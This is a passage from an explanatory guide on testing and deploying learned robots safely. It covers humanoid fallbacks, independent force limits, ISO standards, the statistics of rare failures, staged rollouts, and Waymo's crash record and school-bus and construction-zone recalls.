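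A robot also needs its own timer so that it starts a local fallback if messages stop arriving. A buyer can test this by disconnecting the network at each stage of the task, including when the robot is carrying its heaviest load. The buyer can also test what happens when every robot on the site requests help at the same time.

### A humanoid that sits down

Agility's newest humanoid, Digit 5, has a fallback for a robot that cannot simply switch off. The company unveiled it in September 2026 and plans to ship it in 2027. When its sensors detect someone nearby, it can move out of the way, stop or sit. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. This is a sensible precaution because a robot close to the ground has less far to fall, and once it has settled it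 can lose power without toppling onto anyone.

Sitting down takes time, however, so the robot has to detect people early:

distance needed = person's speed × time to reach a safe state + distance the robot moves meanwhile + margin for sensor error

Suppose someone walks briskly towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second. An arm that takes 0.7 seconds to react and stop, and moves 0.45 metres while doing so, needs about 1.6 metres of separation plus the margin. A humanoid that takes 2.2 seconds to react and lower itself, and moves half a metre while doing so, needs about 4 metres plus the margin. If the person appears from behind a blind corner two metres away, the humanoid will still be lowering itself when they meet. These times are assumptions, not measurements of Digit.

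Sensors elsewhere in the building could detect that person sooner. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that Agility is working with FORT Robotics on systems that give Digit information beyond what its own sensors detect, and on a hand-held control that lets a manager stop a robot.

This fallback also reduces the robot's working time. If somebody passes every two minutes and the robot loses 20 seconds each time, it spends a sixth of its shift getting down and back up. A manager would be tempted to shrink the detection zone. A robot that sits in a narrow aisle can also block an exit, and one holding a heavy box has to lower the box safely too.

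Claims Journal reports that Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours of operation at customers' sites. This is good evidence that they can do useful work but poor evidence about working beside people, because Agility Robotics says it has kept its deployed humanoids behind barriers whenever their motion or stability posed a risk. Claims Journal adds that legged humanoids are less predictable and riskier near people than similar wheeled machines. If the floor is flat, a buyer should consider whether a wheeled robot could do the job.

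### Limits that do not depend on the policy

A learned policy may output a bad movement at any time, so engineers add limits that it cannot override. A separate controller, which needs no information about the robot's task, can compare the measured speed and force with fixed maximums and stop the motors if either is too high. It can also keep the arm out of certain areas, or slow it down when a separate sensor detects a person.

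Engineers can estimate how reliably such a controller works. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that an earlier Digit's safety controller provides functions at performance level d. In machine safety, that level means an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The figure covers failures of the safety function, such as a stop command that does not reach the motors. It does not cover the policy's mistakes or show that the limits are strict enough for the site.

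Person detection is harder to rate, because it often relies on a learned model too. Suppose a policy makes a dangerous movement near someone once every 1,000 hours, and a separate detector misses one person in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous movement gets past the detector once in a million hours. But if both rely on cameras and the lights go out, they may fail together, and the rate could be much closer to once in 1,000 hours. If the policy relies on a camera, a laser scanner or a pressure mat would be a better detector than a second camera.

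Force limits meant to protect people can be too low for heavy work. Lifting Digit 5's full load of 50 pounds takes more than 220 newtons, while a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people allowed no more than 140 newtons of steady force on the chest. A robot that strong has to stay away from people or use a separate, lower force limit whenever it might touch someone.

Limits on speed and force do not prevent actions that are gentle but wrong. The simulated robot that brought a toddler a knife could have moved slowly, gripped it lightly and stopped short of the child. A robot can also put bleach beside the fruit juice or switch on the stove under an empty pan without exceeding any limit. A locked knife drawer or a stove that the robot cannot operate can help. A second model that checks whether each action makes sense may catch some of these errors, but it can also make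 mistakes.

However well a robot plans, it must be able to stop fast, because people sometimes step out from behind shelves without warning. Koetsier reports the view that if a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, something has already gone wrong in its earlier decisions, which is often true but not in these cases.

### What the safety standards require

Most robot safety standards come from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. They are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The standard that applies depends on where the robot works and whether it has to balance.

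The current standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in February 2025. Its first part, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the robot itself, including emergency and protective stops, loss of power, and monitoring of speed limits. For work near people, it also covers keeping a safe distance based on speed, and limiting power and force. The second part covers the complete installation. The standard applies only where the public is excluded and the people present are working adults.

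The 2025 edition avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a whole application can be safe for close work with people. An arm that is harmless holding a sponge is dangerous holding a knife, so a supplier's certificate for the arm does not cover the buyer's use of it.

In June 2026, the published safety standard for service robots, such as those in homes and shops, was still ISO 13482 from 2014. Its replacement was a final draft awaiting approval, so a buyer should check whether it has since come out. An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), gives an idea of the contents. It has sections on power failure, instability while carrying loads, stopping, control of speed and force, and autonomous decisions and actions. A gentle but wrong action would belong in the last of these. If a robot does not meet a requirement, a risk assessment has to determine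 what other protection it needs.

None of these standards fully covers balancing robots in factories and warehouses. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, ISO 13482 leaves out industrial settings, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that have to balance. ISO is drafting a general standard for industrial mobile robots, which also excludes balancing robots.

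ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill the gap. It covers machines that need active control to stay upright and "could become unstable in the absence of power". In June 2026 it was still a committee draft with further rounds of voting ahead, so publication before 2027 was unlikely. It will not cover homes or public places. Agility, a supplier of these robots, proposed the standard and is helping to write it. The company brings useful experience but also gains influence over the rules for its own product.

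ANSI, the US national standards body, lists a separate series of standards for industrial mobile robots, R15.08. The third part, published in 2026, sets out what the user must do to operate them safely. Agility says a technical report on balancing robots is in preparation for that series. In Europe, a new Machinery Regulation replaces the existing directive in early 2027.

A supplier's claim that a walking robot complies with ISO 10218 may be true of its arms and emergency stop, but it does not cover falls. Until ISO 25785-1 is finished, a buyer should ask for the supplier's own fall test results. These should show what happens when the power fails while the robot is lifting its heaviest load, and how far from its feet the robot and the load land.

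## Deciding when wider use is justified and whether a repair worked

A robot can meet every applicable safety standard and still break too many things. Testers have to run the robot and count how often it breaks something, and measuring rare failures this way takes far more trials than most demonstrations include.

### What a clean run of trials can show

Suppose a robot fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean run, at 95% confidence, is the one at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

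(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After n independent trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Fifty trials without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as about 6%.

If a robot causes damage in 0.244% of attempts, as the Amazon robot did, a demonstration of 50 attempts has about an 88% chance of showing no damage. A tester would need about 1,230 attempts (3 ÷ 0.00244) for a 95% chance of seeing damage at least once. Fifty perfect placements are good evidence that a robot can do the job, but very weak evidence about how often it will cause damage.

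Demanding a clean run can also be unfair to the supplier. Suppose a buyer will accept damage in up to 0.1% of picks and asks for 3,000 picks in a row without damage. A robot that damages 0.05%, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time. Passing a test of 30,000 picks with 20 or fewer damaged items would also give 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, and the same robot would pass about 92% of the time.

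The buyer should also ask how many times the supplier ran the test. A robot with Amazon's damage rate has a 5% chance of getting through 1,230 attempts without damage. If the supplier starts again after every run with damage, the robot has about an even chance of completing a damage-free run within 14 runs.

All of these figures assume independent trials, and picks from the same afternoon are not independent. Survey statisticians use a rough correction:

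effective trials = trials ÷ (1 + (trials per session − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ measures how alike the outcomes within a session are, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are always the same. If ρ is 0.05, 3,000 trials in ten sessions of 300 give about as much information as 190 independent trials. If none of them fails, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.6%, compared with 0.1% if all 3,000 were independent. Splitting the same 3,000 trials into 60 sessions of 50 lowers that limit to about 0.34%. Testing for an hour a day over three months is therefore usually better than testing for a week without a break.

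### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

This approach becomes less practical as the harm gets rarer. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to be driven to measure their safety. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

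In 2016 those distances seemed out of reach. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, just short of the smaller distance, 275 million. Waymo said earlier in the year that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week, so the total has probably passed 350 million by now. Even so, the company says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately. The 275 million miles count as proof only if nobody dies in them, and RAND's calculation assumed a single system that never changed, whereas Waymo's miles come from many software releases. At 4 million miles a week, reaching 8.8 billion would take about another 40 years.

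Few makers of robot arms or humanoids can collect anything like this much evidence. They can get an answer sooner by counting milder events, such as an arm entering a space where someone is standing. This works only if the milder events have the same causes as the injuries. A robot that often brushes slowly against people may have a different fault from one that swings at full speed once in five years.

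### Searching near the boundary of failure

Testers can also focus on trials whose outcome is uncertain, since these are the most informative. If a gripper nearly always holds a light, rough box and nearly always drops a heavy, slippery one, repeating either trial adds little, and testers would learn more from boxes between these extremes.

Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, searched for that region in simulation. The robots had to pick up an object and place it, and the conditions varied in up to eight ways, including friction, the object's mass and the number of obstacles. The search had two stages:

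1. Kim spread 20,000 trials evenly over the range of conditions, half on each of two robot arms.
2. For one of the arms, Kim divided each continuous factor's range into ten parts, kept those with a success rate between 30% and 70%, and ran 10,000 more trials there.

The whole search took less than 14 hours on one graphics card. It produced a formula for the friction at which the arm succeeds half the time:

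critical friction = (1.469 + 0.419 × mass) ÷ (3.691 − 1.400 × mass)

With mass in kilograms, the formula gives a required friction coefficient of about 0.43 for a 100-gram object and about 0.82 for a one-kilogram object. Kim's text gives 0.62 for the heavier object, which does not match the formula. A buyer could use such a formula to set an operating limit, such as excluding heavy items in glossy wrapping.

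It is less clear how much the focused second stage helped. Kim used the results to train a model that predicts failure, and its ROC-AUC, the measure used earlier for runtime monitors, rose from 0.754 to 0.780. But the second stage doubled the amount of data for that arm, and Kim did not compare it with another 10,000 evenly spread trials, so the extra data alone may explain the gain. The arm followed a scripted program, so the boundary may be quite different for a learned policy.

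Kim tested seven learned models on 68 other simulated scenarios, and none succeeded even once. One of them, a version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, had succeeded in 97.65% of trials in a different simulator. Kim concludes that a good benchmark score does not show that a model is ready for industrial use. That warning is sensible, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret. The new scenarios changed the objects, the camera and the physics all at once, and the software had to convert each model's outputs into joint movements. A scripted controller completed all 68 scenarios, but it probably did not depend on the images or on that conversion, so its success does not rule out a fault in either. Because all seven models scored zero even in the easiest scenarios, the test set-up is one of the things to check.

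A search like this takes little enough effort to run before any physical trials, and its main use is to choose those trials. If the simulated boundary lies at a friction of 0.5, the tester can run physical trials at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 to find the real boundary. The success rate from a focused search does not estimate the rate in use, because the tester deliberately chose difficult cases. To estimate that rate, the buyer has to weight the result for each condition by that condition's share of operations in the site log.

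### Widening use in stages

Trials before release will still miss failures that are rare or that nobody thought to simulate. A staged release limits the harm from these failures. The robot starts at one site under close supervision and moves to the next stage only when it has met criteria the buyer wrote beforehand. These stages are an invented example for warehouse arms that each make 1,000 picks a day, with a damage limit of 0.1%.

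| Stage | Supervision | Needed to widen use | Reason to pull back |
|---|---|---|---|
| One arm behind a fence, dummy goods | A person at the stop button | Every simulated fault triggers the right fallback | Any movement outside the speed, force or area limits |
| One arm, one aisle, real goods | An attendant within sight | At most 20 damaged items in 30,000 picks, over at least 30 days | Four damaged items in 1,000 picks |
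| Ten arms, the same warehouse | One attendant for all ten | Three months, including the busiest season | The same new fault on two arms |
| A second warehouse | An attendant within sight again | A new site log and the second stage's test | A common condition that the first site did not have |

The limit of four damaged items allows for chance. An arm with the maximum acceptable damage rate of 0.1% would damage an average of one item per 1,000 picks, and would damage four or more in about 2% of batches that size. An arm with five times that rate would reach four in about 73% of batches. A limit of two would catch more bad arms, but it would also stop an arm with the 0.1% rate in about a quarter of batches, and staff would soon learn to ignore the limit.

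Each criterion should be judged separately. *ROBOGATE* also combines its measures into a score out of 100. The GR00T model that never completed a task scored 49, mainly because it was fast and collided with nothing, while the scripted controller, which always succeeded, scored 76. Someone who saw only these totals might think the model was about two-thirds as good as the controller.

Removing the attendant widens use even if the arm stays in the same aisle, so it needs the same caution as moving the arm to a new location. A buyer who removes the attendant in the same week as adding new goods won't know which change caused a new problem. An attendant should be able to return the arm to the previous stage at once, but somebody should have to look at the figures before the arm moves to the next stage.

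Those figures have to include exposure, the amount of use in which something could have gone wrong. Six damaged items in 2,000 picks is a damage rate 100 times higher than six in 200,000. For each incident, the record should give the software version, the conditions and how often the robot had previously handled that situation without trouble.

A small first stage will not reveal every fault. If a fault causes one incident per million operations, an arm that makes 1,000 picks a day would need to run for more than eight years to have a 95% chance of revealing it. Staging limits how many robots have the fault when it first appears, but rare and serious situations still need tests designed for them.

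Waiting also causes harm if the robot would be safer than whatever it replaces. Waymo cites another RAND study, which modelled the release of self-driving cars that were only slightly safer than people and found that this prevented more harm than waiting years for much better ones. The argument is strong for a car that replaces tired and drunk drivers but much weaker for an arm that puts cups away, because hardly anyone gets hurt doing that.

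### Waymo's crash record

Robotaxis have the largest field record of any learned robot that works among the public. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that the distance Waymo's cars drove without a human driver grew from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024 in Phoenix, and from 70,000 miles in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024 in San Francisco.

Waymo compares its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas. The latest figures run to June 2026.

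| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

For its own cars, the company uses the crash reports that federal rules require, whoever was at fault. For human drivers, it uses police reports and estimates of total mileage on the same types of road, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury-crash rate, assuming that people don't report 32% of these crashes to the police.

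Without that last adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. The figure for serious injuries is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Even allowing for chance in so small a number, the reduction would be at least about 85% if the human rate is right.

Teoh and colleagues checked the comparison with a different method in a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the rate of 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less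 often than human drivers did.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. The San Francisco figure may be too low, because the human benchmark included Oakland and other surrounding areas while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself. In Austin, where Waymo had driven very little by then, its rate was 3% higher than the human benchmark. Waymo now reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers there over 21 million miles.

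One objection to these comparisons is that many of the cars are empty and have nobody inside to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. This makes the injury figures look better, but it can't explain the 68%, which includes crashes that only damaged property. Airbag crashes, which also don't depend on who is in the Waymo car, fell by as much as injury crashes did.

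Another objection is that the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That average is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis, since those people drive on its roads. But it makes a robotaxi look better than it should to a careful driver deciding whether to ride in one or drive.

Teoh and colleagues admit that judging crashes from short and partly redacted descriptions is subjective. They also had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures, because no national rule requires companies to report mileage and other companies publish little or none. They want companies to report it monthly, broken down by place and type of operation. Without these reports, outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, calls Waymo's cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless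 cars crash less often than people* (2026).

Taken together, this is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash much less often than the average human driver on city streets. But a good average can coexist with a bad weakness. Suppose people crash four times per million miles in all conditions, and a robotaxi crashes once per million miles. In one situation, which makes up a thousandth of its driving, its rate is 80 per million, twenty times the human one:

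0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 80 ≈ 1.08 crashes per million miles

The robotaxi still crashes 73% less often than people, and fixing the weakness would barely improve its average. But anyone who regularly meets the car in that one situation is much worse off. Averages are especially likely to hide such a weakness in learned robots because cars with the same software, unlike human drivers, tend to make the same mistake.

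Crash rates can also miss a dangerous habit that has not yet caused a crash.

### School buses

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating a Waymo car in Atlanta. According to NHTSA, the car stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of the bus, near students getting off, and along its other side past the stop arm.

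Waymo's explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, such as buses. This feature had caused no known trouble with school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Some cars then stopped correctly for a school bus, calculated that they were in its way, and drove on.

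The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo later traced the first known case to 22 September. Its engineers identified the fault in October and distributed a repair between 5 and 17 November. In December the company decided to classify the repair as a recall. It knew of 12 traffic citations connected to the fault and no collisions.

A small first stage would not have been enough to reveal the fault. Waymo was driving about 2 million miles a week at the time and received 12 citations in about nine weeks, or one per 1.5 million miles. If the company had first put the new release in 1% of its cars, those cars would have needed more than four years to have a 95% chance of even one citation. Fifty staged encounters with a stopped bus on a test track might have revealed the fault in a day.

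When Waymo announced the recall, it called its recent fixes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But its cars continued to pass school buses. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from federal accident investigators, describes a case in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped for the bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the same bus.

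This was the same violation with a different cause. The November repair may have completely removed the fault Waymo had found and still had no effect here, because the car went ahead after a person gave it a wrong answer.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a repair was adequate. Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the repair. NHTSA will also investigate what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency's filing, which gives the share as "a majority" and keeps the total confidential. It also includes Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements around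 school buses and has had no citations since March.

The repair may have helped even if most of the incidents came after it. The fault was in wide use for about nine weeks, or roughly 18 million miles. If the later incidents were counted over the following year, excluding the summer holidays, Waymo may have driven 120 million miles or more during that period. Even if 60% of the incidents came after the repair, the rate per mile would then have fallen by more than three-quarters. But miles are a poor measure of exposure here. The number of stopped school buses the cars met would be more useful, but neither Waymo nor NHTSA has published it.

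Waymo's reply is stronger evidence than it may seem. About 20 school weeks have passed since March. By the rule of three, no citations in 20 weeks puts the rate below about 0.15 a week, compared with 1.3 a week before the repair. That would be a fall of almost 90%, even though the fleet has grown. But a citation requires a camera or a police officer, so the comparison holds only if enforcement stayed the same. The reply also implies that citations continued for some months after a repair that Waymo had called sufficient.

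### Floods and freeway construction

A company can restrict where its robots operate while it works on a repair, as Waymo did with its driverless cars. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road, slowed down and drove into the water. According to TTNews, Waymo limited its cars' access to faster roads where flash floods might occur while it worked on further software safeguards. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, which NHTSA lists as those in use before the change. A restriction like this narrows the operating conditions immediately, even if no one has found the cause.

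The case of freeway construction zones is less reassuring. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six cases in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detect and respond to closures |
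| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it had found and addressed the root causes |
| 8 June | It decided on a recall |
| 16 June | It began updating the software |
| 25 June | Its cars began to return to freeways |

The two restrictions had different conditions for ending. In April, Waymo waited for a measure aimed at closed ramps, the kind of case it had just seen. Less than a month later, its cars entered construction zones another way. According to the filing, they failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A car with the second problem might detect every cone and still drive between them, so better detection would not have been enough.

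Five of the six Phoenix cases happened on one day, and so did all seven in the Bay Area. The 13 failures were not independent and seem to have come from a few construction sites where every car that arrived failed. A month without incidents could just mean that the cars encountered no such site.

The broader June repair improved recognition, changed the priorities, and made cars slow down whenever they detect that they may be in a construction zone. Slowing down reduces the harm from a mistake even when the car has not confirmed that it is in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that still enters a construction zone.

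Neither the school-bus fault nor this one appears in Waymo's crash comparison, because passing a bus without hitting anyone is not a crash and the comparison excludes freeways.

### Checking a repair

The simplest check is to replay the incident by feeding the recorded sensor data to the new software and seeing whether it makes a better choice. Engineers should first replay it with the old software, because if the old version doesn't fail in the replay, a pass by the new one isn't evidence that the repair worked. A policy whose outputs vary at random needs several replays. If the old version fails in 30% of them, one pass by the new version is weak evidence. The new version has to pass nine in a row before the probability that an unrepaired policy would do the same falls below 5%.

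A recording is also reliable only up to the moment when the new software acts differently. If the car drove off in the recording but the new software would have kept it stopped, the recording can't show what would have happened next. Engineers need a simulation or a physical test to find out.

The next step is to test altered versions of the case. For the school bus, a tester could change the light, the number of lanes, the direction of approach and how much of the stop arm a parked van hides. The tester should also change what other parts of the system do, for example by having the remote assistant give the wrong answer, as in Austin, to see whether the car accepts it while the stop arm is plainly visible. Some versions should require the car to drive on, such as when a school bus is parked with its lights off, because a car that waits indefinitely behind every yellow bus would pass all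 the other tests. The engineers who write the repair shouldn't see all of these versions in advance, or their software may handle only those.

Regression tests repeat everything the robot could do before, to find out what the repair has broken. They are especially important for learned policies, because retraining on one situation can change the response to others. In Waymo's August release, for example, a change to its predictions turned an old and useful feature into a fault. The repair prioritizes staying stopped behind a school bus over getting out of other vehicles' way, so the tests should include an ambulance stuck behind the waiting car.

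Evaluators need to compare the two versions' results case by case. If the new version passes 30 cases that the old one failed but fails 10 that the old one passed, the total improves by 20 even though the robot now does worse in 10 situations, one of which may involve a child.

The last check is to monitor the robot in use, which takes longer than companies usually allow when they announce a repair. Suppose a robotaxi used to illegally pass one in 50 of the stopped school buses it encountered. After the repair, 150 encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower than before. Showing that it has fallen at least tenfold would take 1,500 encounters without a violation. The company should count encounters rather than months, because robotaxis meet few school buses when schools are closed.

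The company should also keep separate counts of violations and of the cause it repaired. If violations continue after the old cause has gone, as may have happened with the school buses, the repair worked but the danger remains. The company would then end its restrictions too early if it counted only the old cause, and might discard a good repair if it counted only violations. Until the count of violations is low enough over enough encounters, the robot should avoid the situation wherever it can, for example by staying off streets with school-bus stops when children get on and off.
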